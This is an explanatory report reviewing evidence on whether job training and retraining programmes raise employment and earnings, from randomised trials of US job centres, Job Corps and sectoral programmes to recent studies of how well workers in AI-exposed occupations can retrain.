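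It is less certain than the table suggests that the effects of training grow over time. Only 13% of the training estimates come from randomised trials. Across all types of programme, the average effect in trials fell from 4.4 points in the first year to 0.5 after two years, while in other studies it rose from 0.9 to 11. This is partly because many of the trials tested job-search assistance, which isn't meant to build skills. Once Card and colleagues adjusted for such differences, trials and other studies gave similar results on average. But most of the evidence for later gains still comes from non-randomised comparisons, in which people who chose to train may have had better prospects anyway.

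### The randomised trial of American job centres

The United States funds most of its public job training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA). Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the best test of that system, a trial of similar programmes under the previous law. Between November 2011 and April 2013, the research company and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 job centres to three groups.

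| What the programme offered | Share who took any training within 30 months |
|---|---|
| Basic services, staff help and paid training | 50% |
| Basic services and staff help | 41% |
| Basic services only | 34% |

Basic services were mostly self-service, such as online job listings. Staff help included meetings with a careers adviser and assessments of skills.

Offering paid training made no significant difference to employment or earnings over the 30 months. People who were offered it earned slightly less at first, while more of them were studying, and later earned about the same as those who weren't.

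However, this is weak evidence about the value of a course. So many people in the second group found another way to pay for one that the offer raised the share who trained by only 9 percentage points. If a course added $3,000 a year to the pay of everyone who took it, average pay would have been $270 higher in the first group than in the second, which is hard to tell apart from zero.

In the first group, 31% of people took a course paid for by the programme, but only 9% of the group trained who otherwise would not have. By a rough estimate, 22 of every 31 funded trainees would have trained anyway. Economists call the spending on those trainees deadweight. It may still have spared them debt or let them choose a better course, but it did not increase the number of trained workers.

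Staff help did better, raising earnings by $3,300 over three years according to administrative records, or by $7,100 over 30 months according to surveys. The $3,300 figure is safer because it covers everyone in the trial and does not rely on people's memory. Mathematica put the net benefit to society at between $3,000 and $8,500 a person. These returns are surprisingly large, since people offered staff help received on average only 27 more minutes of one-to-one assistance than those who were not. They also went to more workshops and were more likely to earn a certificate, perhaps because advisers steered them to better courses.

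Some of the training seems to have been a poor match for local jobs. Only about two in five people who trained for an occupation found work in it, and one in five trainees dropped out. Training designed with employers in a single industry has done better in several trials.

Three-quarters of the people in this trial had no more than a high-school education, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. The unemployment rate was about 8% when most of them enrolled. The results may not apply to graduates looking for a first job in 2026, who have different problems.

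### Two verdicts on Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered American workers much more than the job centres did. If the government agreed that a group of workers had lost their jobs to foreign competition, they could get up to two years of publicly funded training and extended unemployment benefit while they studied. The programme did not cover people who had never had a job or whose employer had replaced them with software. But it is the closest large American precedent for helping people whose old jobs will not return.

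*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) matched participants from 26 states with similar manufacturing workers who had claimed unemployment insurance at the same time, in 2005 and 2006. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with 6 weeks in the comparison group, and 51% of them earned a qualification, compared with 21%. But in the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. Only 37% of those who had trained for an occupation worked in it.

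Younger participants' losses in employment and earnings were no longer statistically significant from the middle of the third year. Older participants were still behind when the study ended.

The programme's results were hurt by timing, because many trainees finished their courses at the height of the 2008 recession, whereas most of the comparison group had gone back to work before it. The results also depended on the choice of comparison group. Some of its members had found new jobs quickly, which suggests that they were easier to employ. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefit, participants were more likely to have a job at the end of the study and earned about the same. They treated these results as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because the comparison leaves out everyone in the original group who found work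 quickly.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoids the problem of choosing similar workers by using differences in leniency among the government investigators who decide whether each group of workers qualifies. If the government assigns cases more or less at random, workers with a lenient investigator should otherwise resemble those with a strict one.

Suppose one investigator approves 80% of cases and another approves 60%. If the first investigator's workers later earn $2,000 more on average, only the extra approvals, which make up 20% of cases, can explain the difference. The average gain for workers whose approval depended on the investigator is therefore $2,000 divided by 0.2, or $10,000.

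Hyman used records on about 300,000 workers to estimate that workers gave up about $10,000 in pay while training but had earned roughly $50,000 more in total after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In places with high unemployment, approved workers were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area for work and 28 points more likely to change industry.

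The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. It faded only in states where training was short, so Hyman suspects that the skills taught in short vocational courses went out of date. A course that prepares someone for tasks AI will soon do could lose its value even faster.

Hyman's study is the more convincing of the two because it relies less on finding comparable workers and follows them for ten years instead of four. But its estimate applies only to workers whose claims some investigators would have approved and others would have denied. Workers whose claims any investigator would have approved may have gained more or less. The two studies' results for the first four years also differ less than they seem to, because both found that people lose pay while they train.

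### Community-college courses

Many displaced American workers retrain at a community college, a public college that offers courses of up to two years. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) followed people in Washington State who had lost long-held jobs. A year's worth of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women.

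Earnings gains depended more on the subject studied than on the time spent. A year of technical vocational courses, mathematics or science raised earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women, while less technical courses added little or nothing. These difference-in-differences estimates compare displaced workers who studied with those who did not, so they are too high if workers who chose hard technical courses would have seen their earnings grow faster anyway.

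### Programmes for young people

Young people have generally gained less from these programmes than other participants. After adjusting for the type of programme and other differences, Card and colleagues found that the effect on employment was about 3 percentage points lower for under-25s than for groups of mixed ages, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They had only five estimates of effects on young people's employment after more than two years, and these averaged close to zero.

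A later review, *Do Youth Employment Programs Improve Labor Market Outcomes?* (Kluve et al., 2019), covered 113 evaluations from around the world. Just over a third of the results showed a significant gain in employment or earnings. Programmes did better in poorer countries and when they combined several kinds of help.

Evidence from poorer countries is mixed. McKenzie (2017), in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?*, estimated that for every 100 people offered vocational training, fewer than three found a job they would not have found otherwise. McKenzie argues that urban labour markets in these countries often work reasonably well, so such programmes have less to fix.

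The trial of Job Corps, the largest American training programme for disadvantaged young people, has the longest follow-up of any training trial. The programme takes people aged 16 to 24, most of whom live at a training centre while they study. It serves over 60,000 people a year and costs more than $1.5 billion annually, or about $25,000 per person. From late 1994 to early 1996, researchers randomly assigned eligible applicants to Job Corps or a control group. *National Job Corps Study* (Schochet, 2018) used tax records to follow 15,127 of them for about 20 years.

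Participants gained the equivalent of an extra year of schooling, were about 15% less likely to be arrested than the control group, and earned more than that group in the third and fourth years. In years five to nine, only those who had applied at ages 20 to 24 still earned more. The table shows the effects on participants about two decades after they applied.

| Age at application | Employment, 2013 (points) | Employment, 2014 (points) | Employment, 2015 (points) | Earnings, 2015 |
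|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | –0.8 | 0.0 | –0.3 | +$324 |
| 18–19 | –4.6 | –4.6 | –2.3 | –$263 |
| 20–24 | +4.2 | +4.2 | +4.2 | +$1,265 |
| All | –0.7 | –0.4 | +0.1 | +$383 |

Overall, Job Corps had no lasting effect on employment or earnings. In 2015, 64% of both groups had a job with an employer.

The gain for the oldest applicants has attracted the most attention. The abstract of the journal version, *Long‐Run Labor Market Effects of the Job Corps Program* (Schochet, 2021), reports it along with a 40% fall in the share of this group receiving disability benefits. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews policy evaluations, criticised the article for selective reporting. The criticism is reasonable, because the margin of error on the 4.2-point gain is nearly 5 points either way, so the gain could be due to chance. The losses among 18- and 19-year-olds in 2013 and 2014 are less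 likely to be due to chance. It is also hard to see why the same programme would harm 19-year-olds but help people a year older.

However, the oldest group's gain was consistent with the earlier follow-up, in which it had also done better. According to Schochet, the benefits to society exceeded the costs for this group but not for Job Corps as a whole.

A programme can also help in ways that early evaluations miss. The Civilian Conservation Corps employed and trained young Americans from 1933 to 1942. Aizer, Early and colleagues linked its records to census, social security and death records. Men who served longer did not have better jobs or wages soon afterwards, but they earned more over their lifetimes and lived longer. Length of service was not random, so the researchers used results from the Job Corps trial to adjust for differences between men who stayed and men who left.

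### Crowding out

Nearly all of these studies compare people who got help with people who did not. If a trained applicant gets a job that an untrained one would otherwise have had, the number of people in work stays the same. Economists call this crowding out. An ordinary trial still counts the trained applicant's job as a gain, and if the untrained applicant is in the control group, their loss makes the measured effect even larger.

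Crepon, Duflo and colleagues designed a trial in France to measure whether helping some job seekers reduces other job seekers' chances of finding work (*Do labor market policies have displacement effects?*, 2012). In 2007 the French government had begun paying private agencies to help young graduates find jobs. According to J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement*, a quarter to a third of French university graduates had no stable job three years after finishing.

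The researchers first drew lots to decide whether the agencies in each of 235 local labour markets would offer help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible job seekers. They then drew lots among the job seekers in each market to decide who would be offered help.

An invented example shows why they needed both steps. In one town, nobody gets help and 20 of 100 graduates find a stable job. In a similar town, 50 of 100 graduates get help. Of those 50, 12 find a stable job, compared with 8 of the other 50. Within the second town, help seems to raise the chance of a stable job from 16% to 24%. But 20 graduates find stable jobs in each town, so the programme only changes who gets them.

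In a French programme, graduates offered help were more likely to have a stable job after eight months than graduates in the same area who were not offered it. The advantage did not last, and it came partly at the expense of the graduates who were not offered help. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

Crowding out was worse where jobs were scarce. When 50 graduates apply for each opening, helping one of them mostly means that they get a job another graduate would have got. There is less crowding out when employers have vacancies they can't fill, because plenty of openings remain for other graduates. Crowding out was also worse where graduates competed mainly with other educated workers, as they do for most entry-level office jobs.

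This complicates another result from Card and colleagues, who found that programmes tend to have larger effects in recessions. One possible reason is that people give up less by studying when jobs are scarce. But crowding out would produce the same pattern, because in a weak market job seekers who get help more often take jobs that others would have got. Most evaluations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

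Training should crowd out fewer job seekers than job-search assistance if it teaches skills that employers can't find. For example, a hospital with unfilled nursing posts can hire an extra nurse when someone qualifies. Retraining a laid-off copywriter to compete for a shrinking number of marketing jobs is closer to the French case. American employers are hiring fewer young people into AI-exposed occupations, so courses that lead to those jobs are likely to crowd out more job seekers than they would have a few years ago.

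### Costs and benefits of retraining one worker

This example uses Hyman's figures for Trade Adjustment Assistance to work out who gains and who pays. Training cost about $10,000 a year and extended unemployment benefit about $15,000 a year. The example assumes two years of both and a tax rate of 25%. The $50,000 earnings gain is after subtracting pay lost during training.

| | Worker | Taxpayers | Society |
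|---|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings over ten years | +$50,000 | – | +$50,000 |
| Tax on those earnings | –$12,500 | +$12,500 | – |
| Unemployment benefit | +$30,000 | –$30,000 | – |
| Cost of training | – | –$20,000 | –$20,000 |
| Total | +$67,500 | –$37,500 | +$30,000 |

The benefit payments cancel out for society as a whole because they move money from taxpayers to workers. Taxpayers do not get their money back, even though the programme is worthwhile overall. If the extra earnings are largest just after training and shrink evenly to nothing, discounting at 3% a year lowers society's gain to about $23,000. Hyman used a stricter test that counted the benefit payments as a cost, and estimated an annual return of between 0% and 9.1%.

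The official calculation, the U.S. Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2013), instead found a loss to society of $53,802 per participant, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, in which the conservative Heritage Foundation urged Congress to let the programme expire. About half of that loss fell on the participants themselves. The calculation used earnings estimates from the negative 2012 evaluation, so it exaggerates the loss if that evaluation's comparison group was easier to employ from the start.

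Neither calculation allows for crowding out. In the example, about $33,500 of the extra earnings came from working more, and some of that work might otherwise have gone to other people. If half of it would have gone to them, society's gain before discounting falls from $30,000 to about $13,000. If all of it would have, society loses about $3,500 per retrained worker, although the worker is still $67,500 better off.

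## Why do some training programmes work much better than others?

The training programmes with the best results in randomised trials mostly work by getting people into better-paid industries. They provide sectoral training, which prepares people for specific jobs in one industry and is designed with employers who are hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four large evaluations and found that participants earned 12 to 34% more than the control group in the latest year measured. Job Corps and similar programmes for young people raised earnings by less than 10%. But several of the successful sectoral programmes train people for IT support and finance, where AI can now do many of a beginner's tasks.

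### From application to first job

Per Scholas, a non-profit that began in the Bronx in New York, teaches IT skills to low-income adults. Applicants need a high-school diploma or its equivalent, and in the first trial they also had to read and do mathematics at the level of a 15-year-old. Staff choose people who seem likely to finish the course but are not so qualified that they could easily find a job without it.

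Training takes 15 weeks and prepares people for jobs such as help-desk technician. Participants work towards A+, a certificate that IT employers recognise, which covers repairing computers and solving network problems. Employers help decide what the course covers. Participants also practise interviews, and staff introduce graduates to companies that are hiring. In the version tested in the second trial, staff also stayed in touch with graduates, coached them towards promotion and helped them find new work quickly if they lost a job.

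Year Up, now called Year Up United, takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but are neither studying nor working full-time. They spend six months in class and then six months as interns, often at large companies. During the trial, they received about $150 a week while in class and $220 while interning. Project QUEST, in San Antonio, Texas, supports low-income adults through community-college courses, mostly in health care, for an average of 23 months.

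### Gains in the trials

The costs below are in different years' prices. The second Per Scholas trial was part of WorkAdvance, which tested one model at four organisations.

| Programme | People in the trial | Gain in yearly earnings | Latest result | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up | 2,544 | $8,251 (30%) in year 7 | No sign of fading | $28,290 |
| Per Scholas, first trial | 443 | $4,663 (32%) in year 2 | Trial ended at two years | – |
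| Per Scholas, second trial | 700 | $5,466 (15%) in year 8 | $1,971 (5%) in year 10, not significant | About $8,000 |
| WorkAdvance, all four sites | 2,564 | $1,965 (13%) in years 2 and 3 | 12% in year 6 | $4,500–7,500, after subtracting services the control group used |
| Project QUEST | 410 | $5,726 (20%) in year 9 | $4,616 (15%) in year 11 | About $14,400 |

Among programmes for young people, Year Up has the strongest evidence. Abt Global, the research company that ran the trial, found large gains at nearly all eight sites. *Benefits That Last* (Fein and Dastrup, 2022) estimates that over seven years the programme returned $2.46 to society for each dollar it cost. Employers covered 59% of the cost by paying for interns, according to Arnold Ventures (2026), an American philanthropy that reviews trials of social programmes.

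Per Scholas is much cheaper. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) puts the total earnings gain over ten years at about $42,000 a person, roughly five times the cost. Arnold Ventures also funded the long-term follow-up. The yearly gain shrank to 6% in year 9 and 5% in year 10. Chance could explain the drop, because people's earnings spread out as they age, which makes a given difference harder to detect. AI probably doesn't explain it, since everyone had joined the trial by June 2013 and their tenth year ended by mid-2023.

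QUEST participants earned slightly less than the control group for two years while they studied, and their gain became statistically significant only in year 4. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* reports that the gain in year 11 was only marginally significant. It is less clear how well QUEST suits young people. Participants aged 25 to 64 were more likely than those aged 18 to 24 to earn at least $24,000 a year, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, though older people tend to earn more anyway.

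### Entry to better-paid industries

Katz and colleagues used the WorkAdvance trial to test why sectoral training works. Most of the earnings gain must have come from better pay for people who would have worked anyway, rather than from more people finding work. In the second and third years, the control group had earnings in about five of the eight quarters and made about $5,800 in each of those five. People offered training worked only about 0.25 more quarters, or three weeks, but earned $3,900 more over the two years. If the extra work alone had produced that gain, it would have paid $15,700 a quarter.

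People offered training got better pay largely by changing industry. Among them, 45% worked in the industry their local programme trained people for, compared with about 21% of the control group. The gains were largest where that industry paid well.

| Organisation | Commonest job among trainees who entered the industry | Average US pay in that job | Rise in share working in the industry (points) | Gain in yearly earnings, years 2 and 3 |
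|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas | IT support specialist | $48,959 | 42 | $4,877 (31%) |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Personal care aide | $13,026 | 18 | $1,532 (12%), not significant |
| Madison Strategies, Oklahoma | Lorry driver | $30,464 | 23 | $870 (6%), not significant |
| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | Pest control worker | $27,193 | 11 | –$90 (–1%), not significant |

St. Nick's Alliance trained people for pest control and for cleaning up hazardous waste. The training got more of them into those jobs, but the industries they entered paid no better on average than the ones they would otherwise have worked in. St. Nick's Alliance had the highest net cost of the four programmes, and Per Scholas had the lowest.

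The choice of industry explains only part of the gain in pay. If the whole gain had come from moving people into the target industries, each move would have had to raise pay by about $10,500 a year. In the control group, people in the target industries earned only about $5,000 more than everyone else. The programmes probably also got trainees better jobs within those industries, or raised the pay of some who worked elsewhere.

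College courses show a similar pattern. Leung and Pei (2023) matched unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college with similar people who did not. Those who enrolled earned less for two years, then 6% more three to four years after starting. The gain came from people who changed industry, particularly those who moved into health care.

### Certificates, support and screening

Sectoral programmes teach general skills, which employers have little reason to pay for. A certificate also lets employers check that an applicant they don't know has those skills. Per Scholas raised the share of people with a relevant certificate from 8% to 54% in its second trial, and Year Up raised it from 16% to 37%.

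Katz and colleagues think such skills are an important part of the explanation, but none of these trials tested the effect of certificates separately. The closest evidence they cite is a trial in Uganda by Alfonsi and colleagues, in which the gains from certified vocational training lasted longer than those from equally long training inside a single firm.

Another possibility is that trainees simply entered an industry during a shortage of skilled workers. Their advantage would then probably fade as other people learned the same skills. Katz and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because the gains had lasted five to eleven years. Later results for Per Scholas, which were weaker in years 9 and 10, make that argument less secure for IT.

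Support and job placement do not seem to be enough without training. Madison Strategies and Towards Employment at first placed about half of their participants in jobs before training them. Disappointed with the results, they switched to training almost everyone first. Later participants gained more than earlier ones, but the difference could be due to chance or to the organisations' growing experience.

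Screening alone cannot explain the results. Researchers randomly assigned only people who had passed it, so the control group had been screened too. Screening can still make the effect larger if it selects people who can do the work but whom employers would normally overlook. Employers may also trust the organisation's judgement, which helps only the people it recommends. The trials therefore measure the effect of training only on people who pass the screening.

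### Weaker copies of the model

Several later sectoral programmes in health care, including the federal Health Profession Opportunity Grants and programmes in San Diego and Seattle, had no detectable effect on earnings after three years. Katz and colleagues point out that participants received hardly any more training than the control group. The programmes also seem to have led to lower-paid care jobs than QUEST did.

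A programme at Pima Community College in Arizona helped many more people gain qualifications, but their earnings had not risen by the third year. It is too early to call the programme a failure, given how long QUEST took to raise earnings. A manufacturing programme in Illinois had better results, raising the share of people with certificates by 55 percentage points and earnings by 28% in the second year.

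These results suggest asking whether participants in a new sectoral programme will get much more training than they would have found for themselves, and whether the jobs at the end pay much more than the ones they could already get, since calling a course "sectoral" doesn't guarantee either.

### Why successful programmes are hard to expand

A larger programme has to find more applicants who are suitable, or accept people who are less likely to finish. It also needs staff who know local employers well. Per Scholas had years of experience before WorkAdvance, whereas two of the three organisations with weaker results were setting up essentially new programmes. Both trials of Per Scholas took place in the Bronx, and a trial at its other sites is still under way. QUEST has been trialled in only one city and one industry. It now helps run San Antonio's much larger, taxpayer-funded Ready to Work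 programme, which has struggled, according to the San Antonio Report.

Expanding Year Up would also require many more internships. Year Up reported Fein's estimate that a million young adults could take part for around $14 billion of public money if the government paid half the cost. Employers would presumably have to pay most of the other $14 billion and find useful work for a million beginners. The estimate assumes that the programme would work as well at that size.

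The number of vacancies also limits how well a programme can work. If a city's employers need 500 IT support staff a year, a programme that trains 100 people may help to fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty, but if it trains 2,000, most of them will be competing with each other for the same jobs. None of these trials measured how often trainees took jobs that other people would have got. Katz and colleagues expect this effect to be modest, because the programmes choose growing industries and anyone they displace from a well-paid job can probably find another. The point about growing industries is now weaker for IT.

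### AI and the jobs these programmes train for

Every trial described here recruited its participants before generative AI, so none shows what the same training is worth in 2026. In New York, where Per Scholas built its record, entry-level technology hiring has fallen sharply for both graduates and people on training programmes, according to the Center for an Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC’s Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026).

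The two groups may increasingly compete for the same jobs. Unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering is about 7.1% (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026, *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, Associated Press). Graduates who cannot get programming jobs may apply for help-desk jobs instead, making those jobs harder to get for people with only 15 weeks of training.

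Per Scholas disputes that demand has collapsed. Its president, Brazill (2026), writes in *AI is redefining entry-level tech roles* that more of its graduates found a first job in 2025 than in any earlier year. This is a count, so it doesn't show whether a larger share of graduates found work. For example, a programme that went from placing 800 of 1,000 graduates to placing 900 of 1,500 would set a record even though its placement rate fell from 80% to 60%.

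Brazill says that five years ago, a graduate of the software course would have spent most of the day building web pages line by line. Employers now expect graduates to direct AI tools and check the code the tools produce, according to Brazill, who also cites an analysis of entry-level adverts on LinkedIn in which more than 60% of those in software and IT asked for at least three years' experience. Brazill sees this as a mistake that employers could fix by rewriting the adverts. The requirement may also mean that employers no longer want beginners. In either case, it shuts out people who have just finished a short course.

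Other programmes have changed what they teach. Launchpad Philly began in 2022 by teaching coding to high-school students and recent graduates in Philadelphia, and is now adding AI skills and project management (Redelmeier, 2026, *A program that taught Philly kids to code*). Changing a course has worked before. Per Scholas moved from computer repair to a wider range of IT skills between its two trials, and earnings rose in both, though the industry it was training people for was growing at the time.

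Job placement figures are scarce. TripleTen, a commercial coding school, says that nearly two-thirds of its graduates found jobs over the past year, down from 82% in its previous report. The two figures may not cover the same length of time, and the school does not offer the kind of sectoral training tested in the trials. Still, the drop suggests that short technology courses lead to jobs less often than they used to.

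Year Up is particularly vulnerable to AI because its finances depend on employers paying for beginners' work. If AI can do most of an intern's tasks, a company has less reason to pay. Some employers still do. Stanford University lists a fee of $30,000 for a six-month intern in fields that include IT support and data analytics. In September 2026, Year Up United (2026) was recruiting in Providence, Rhode Island, where the bank Citizens has been its partner for 20 years. These examples don't show how many interns get a permanent job.

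These programmes could lose much of their effect and still be worth running. If AI halved the number of extra people Per Scholas gets into IT, and the earnings gain halved with it, the gain over ten years would fall from $42,000 to $21,000, still well above the $8,000 cost. Halving Year Up's benefits would cut the return on each dollar from $2.46 to $1.23, which would leave little margin if graduates also displace other job seekers.

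A city can train more people by spending less on each, but none of the trials tested a programme as cheap as New York's. The city is putting $10 million into training 40,000 people for AI jobs (Gioino, 2026, *No city employs more tech workers than New York*). That is $250 a person, though AI companies are also contributing credits and certificates. At Per Scholas's cost per person, the same money would train 1,250 people. The non-profit involved in New York's programme has so far trained about 500 people in AI.

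Health care is the obvious alternative to IT. The research director of the job site Indeed told Semafor in May 2026 that graduates in computer science, business and data analytics faced the worst job market, while openings for nurses and therapists remained. QUEST shows that training for such jobs can raise pay for more than a decade. But the training takes about two years, and the shorter health courses in San Diego and Seattle had no measurable effect on pay.

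## Can workers retrain out of jobs exposed to AI?

Some workers can retrain out of AI-exposed jobs, at least among low-paid Americans who have already held a job. People from AI-exposed occupations who took a publicly funded course later earned more than similar people who only got help with their job search. But most people who use the US public system receive no training, and many return to the kind of work they did before. The evidence comes mainly from two studies of the same government records, and neither was a randomised trial.

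### Earnings after a WIOA course

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines 1.9 million cases of a person taking occupational training funded under WIOA between 2012 and 2024. It compares the trainees with matched people who went to the same public system but received only job-search assistance.

Before 2020, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $900 a quarter more than the comparison workers they were matched with. By 2022–2024, the gain had risen to about $2,900. Trainees from less exposed occupations had large gains throughout. Hyman and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI.

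A gain of $2,900 a quarter is $11,600 a year, more than in any of the randomised trials of sectoral training. The size of this gain is a reason to doubt that the courses produced all of it, since trainees choose to take a course and need a caseworker's approval. Hyman and colleagues argue that the caseworkers' decisions make entry to training partly a matter of chance. In his earlier study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, Hyman could use differences between lenient and strict investigators to estimate the programme's effect, but the same method can't be used here because the WIOA records don't identify the caseworker.

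Hyman and colleagues still matched people carefully. In the version published in August 2025, they paired people who had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and quintile of AI exposure, then chose the closest match on age, sex, schooling, benefits and location. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings in the three quarters before the programme, although the researchers had not matched them on earnings. Comparisons between groups of trainees are probably more reliable than the estimated size of the gain, because any bias that affects all groups equally cancels out.

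### What changed after August 2025

The August 2025 version had a different emphasis.

| | August 2025 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Training spells | 1.6 million, 2012–2023 | 1.9 million, 2012–2024 |
| Quarterly gain for trainees from exposed jobs | About $1,470, all years combined | About $900 before 2020, $2,900 by 2022–2024 |
| Main explanation for the recent gains | Employers were short of workers | Trainees moved into less exposed jobs |
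| Training for AI-related work | 29% lower gain for people aiming at AI-intensive jobs | Courses in AI-complementary skills explain a small part of the rise |

The change of explanation affects how much retraining is likely to help in 2026. If courses helped because employers were very short of staff, they should help less now that American firms are hiring little. But if the gains came from leaving exposed work, they could last for as long as less exposed occupations keep hiring. The two explanations are hard to separate because workers were unusually scarce for part of 2022–2024.

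The 29% penalty is better evidence against training for another exposed job than against learning to use AI. Hyman and colleagues called an occupation AI-intensive if it had a high exposure score, whether or not anyone in it used AI. The most common highly exposed jobs in their data were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, so someone who trained as an office clerk counted as aiming at AI-intensive work. Trainees aiming at AI-intensive work gained about $1,040 a quarter, compared with the average of $1,470 for people from exposed jobs.

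In the 2025 version, most trainees moved to occupations at least as exposed to AI as their old ones, although those who left exposed work had larger gains.

### The AI Retrainability Index

Hyman and colleagues also ranked occupations by how well people who leave them can retrain for more exposed, better-paid work. For each move between occupations, their AI Retrainability Index multiplies two numbers:

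change in exposure × earnings gain

The earnings gain and the change in exposure are both relative to the matched person who did not train. The change in exposure is measured in standard deviations and can be negative. The researchers rescale the earnings gain to run from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. They then combine the moves out of each occupation into one score.

Four invented moves show how this works.

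| Move | Change in exposure | Rescaled earnings gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a more exposed job with much better pay | +0.5 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| To a more exposed job with slightly better pay | +0.5 | 0.2 | +0.10 |
| To a less exposed job with slightly better pay | –0.5 | 0.2 | –0.10 |
| To a less exposed job with much better pay | –0.5 | 0.9 | –0.45 |

The last person did what the later version of the research found most profitable, yet gets the worst score. So the index is a poor guide to whether people can retrain out of exposed jobs. It was designed to show who can move further into AI-related work.

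Only three broad occupational groups had positive scores in the 2025 version: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts, design and media. Paralegals were the largest occupation in the legal group. Hyman and colleagues estimated that 25 to 40% of individual occupations were "AI retrainable", meaning that trainees from them moved, on average, to jobs that paid more and were more exposed to AI.

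They consider this a large share, given how little most trainees had earned. But by their main measure, only 26 to 28% of individual trainees met both conditions. If each trainee had a 50% chance of higher pay and an independent 50% chance of higher exposure, 25% would meet both.

### Moves out of routine work

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) gives a less encouraging account. It starts with over 23 million completed spells in WIOA programmes, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Only about 4.5% included formal training. The rest consisted of lighter help such as job matching and careers advice.

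Jacobs and Canedy measured exposure to automation by how routine a job is, because the tasks computers replaced in the years they studied were mostly routine. Each person's score gives a weight of one half to the change in pay and one quarter each to the changes in routine mental work and routine manual work. The score runs from –1 to 1, and 0 means no change.

The average score was just above zero, and most of the improvement came from pay. Among participants with adequate records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that WIOA gives vulnerable people a second chance at steady work but rarely moves them into jobs less exposed to automation.

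The results for people who received training are more mixed. About 76% earned more afterwards, and 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work. That is nearly double the share among those who had no training (about 22%), though Jacobs and Canedy call the increase slight. Trainees' most common jobs before the programme were customer service representative and cashier. Afterwards, 16% were lorry drivers and 13% were nurses or medical assistants.

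### Why the two studies differ

Several differences in method explain how both studies can be right.

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Trainees | Everyone beyond self-service, few of them trainees |
| Usable records | About 108,000 matched spells (2025 version) | About 230,000 spells |
| Exposure | Tasks that AI could do | Routine tasks |
| Main comparison | Matched people who got job-search help | The same people before and after |
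| Main result | Large earnings gains, mostly from leaving exposed jobs | Higher pay for many, little change in routine work |

The finding that WIOA rarely moves people out of automatable work is weak evidence about what its courses can do. If 95 of every 100 participants receive no training, a course could greatly improve the job prospects of the other five without changing the overall average much.

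Whether a job change counts as an improvement can depend on how exposure is measured. A customer service representative who becomes a lorry driver leaves a job that language models can largely do for one that they mostly can't, so the move is a success by a measure of AI exposure. But driving involves a lot of routine manual work, so the same move can be a step backwards on Jacobs and Canedy's score. Neither measure covers every risk, since a self-driving lorry could replace the driver without using a language model.

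Comparing people's pay before and after training also exaggerates the gain. People often enter training just after their earnings have dropped, and some of those earnings would have recovered anyway. Suppose a clerk's earnings fall from $8,000 a quarter to $4,000 because her employer cuts her hours. She then takes a course and earns $8,000 a quarter again afterwards. Her pay has doubled since just before the course, but it might have recovered without it.

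Hyman and colleagues' matching removes this rebound if the matched person had a similar temporary drop in earnings, but not if that person has always earned $4,000 a quarter. The researchers have only three quarters of earlier earnings, so they can't tell a person whose earnings are about to recover from one whose earnings have always been that low.

These differences don't fully explain one conflict. Jacobs and Canedy ran a matched comparison modelled on Hyman and colleagues' method, but also matched people on earlier pay. In this comparison, formal training lowered their combined score by 0.009, which is close to zero. More routine work may have offset trainees' gains in pay, or the gains may have come largely from the rebound, as Jacobs and Canedy believe. Their matches were imperfect, though, and they had to use many comparison people more than once. They advise against treating the estimates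 as definitive.

Missing data weaken both studies. Local agencies decide whether to report occupations, so Jacobs and Canedy could calculate a full score for only about 1% of spells. Both main samples also leave out people who were still out of work after the programme. Hyman and colleagues found almost the same earnings gains when they relaxed this restriction. Jacobs and Canedy needed later earnings to calculate a score, so they think their results are too favourable.

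### Which workers could adapt

Training records cover only people who sought help. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, instead estimated how well workers across the United States could cope with losing their job. They scored 356 occupations, covering 96% of the workforce, on what they call adaptive capacity. The score gives equal weight to four things:

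- savings that people could spend quickly, after subtracting unsecured debts
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those used in other jobs
- how many jobs there are per square mile where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The skills measure is an average of the occupation's similarity to every other occupation, weighted by each one's number of jobs and projected growth. For example, suppose there were only two other occupations, one with 1 million jobs and a similarity of 0.9, and the other with 3 million jobs and a similarity of 0.5. With no growth in either, the average would be (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.6.

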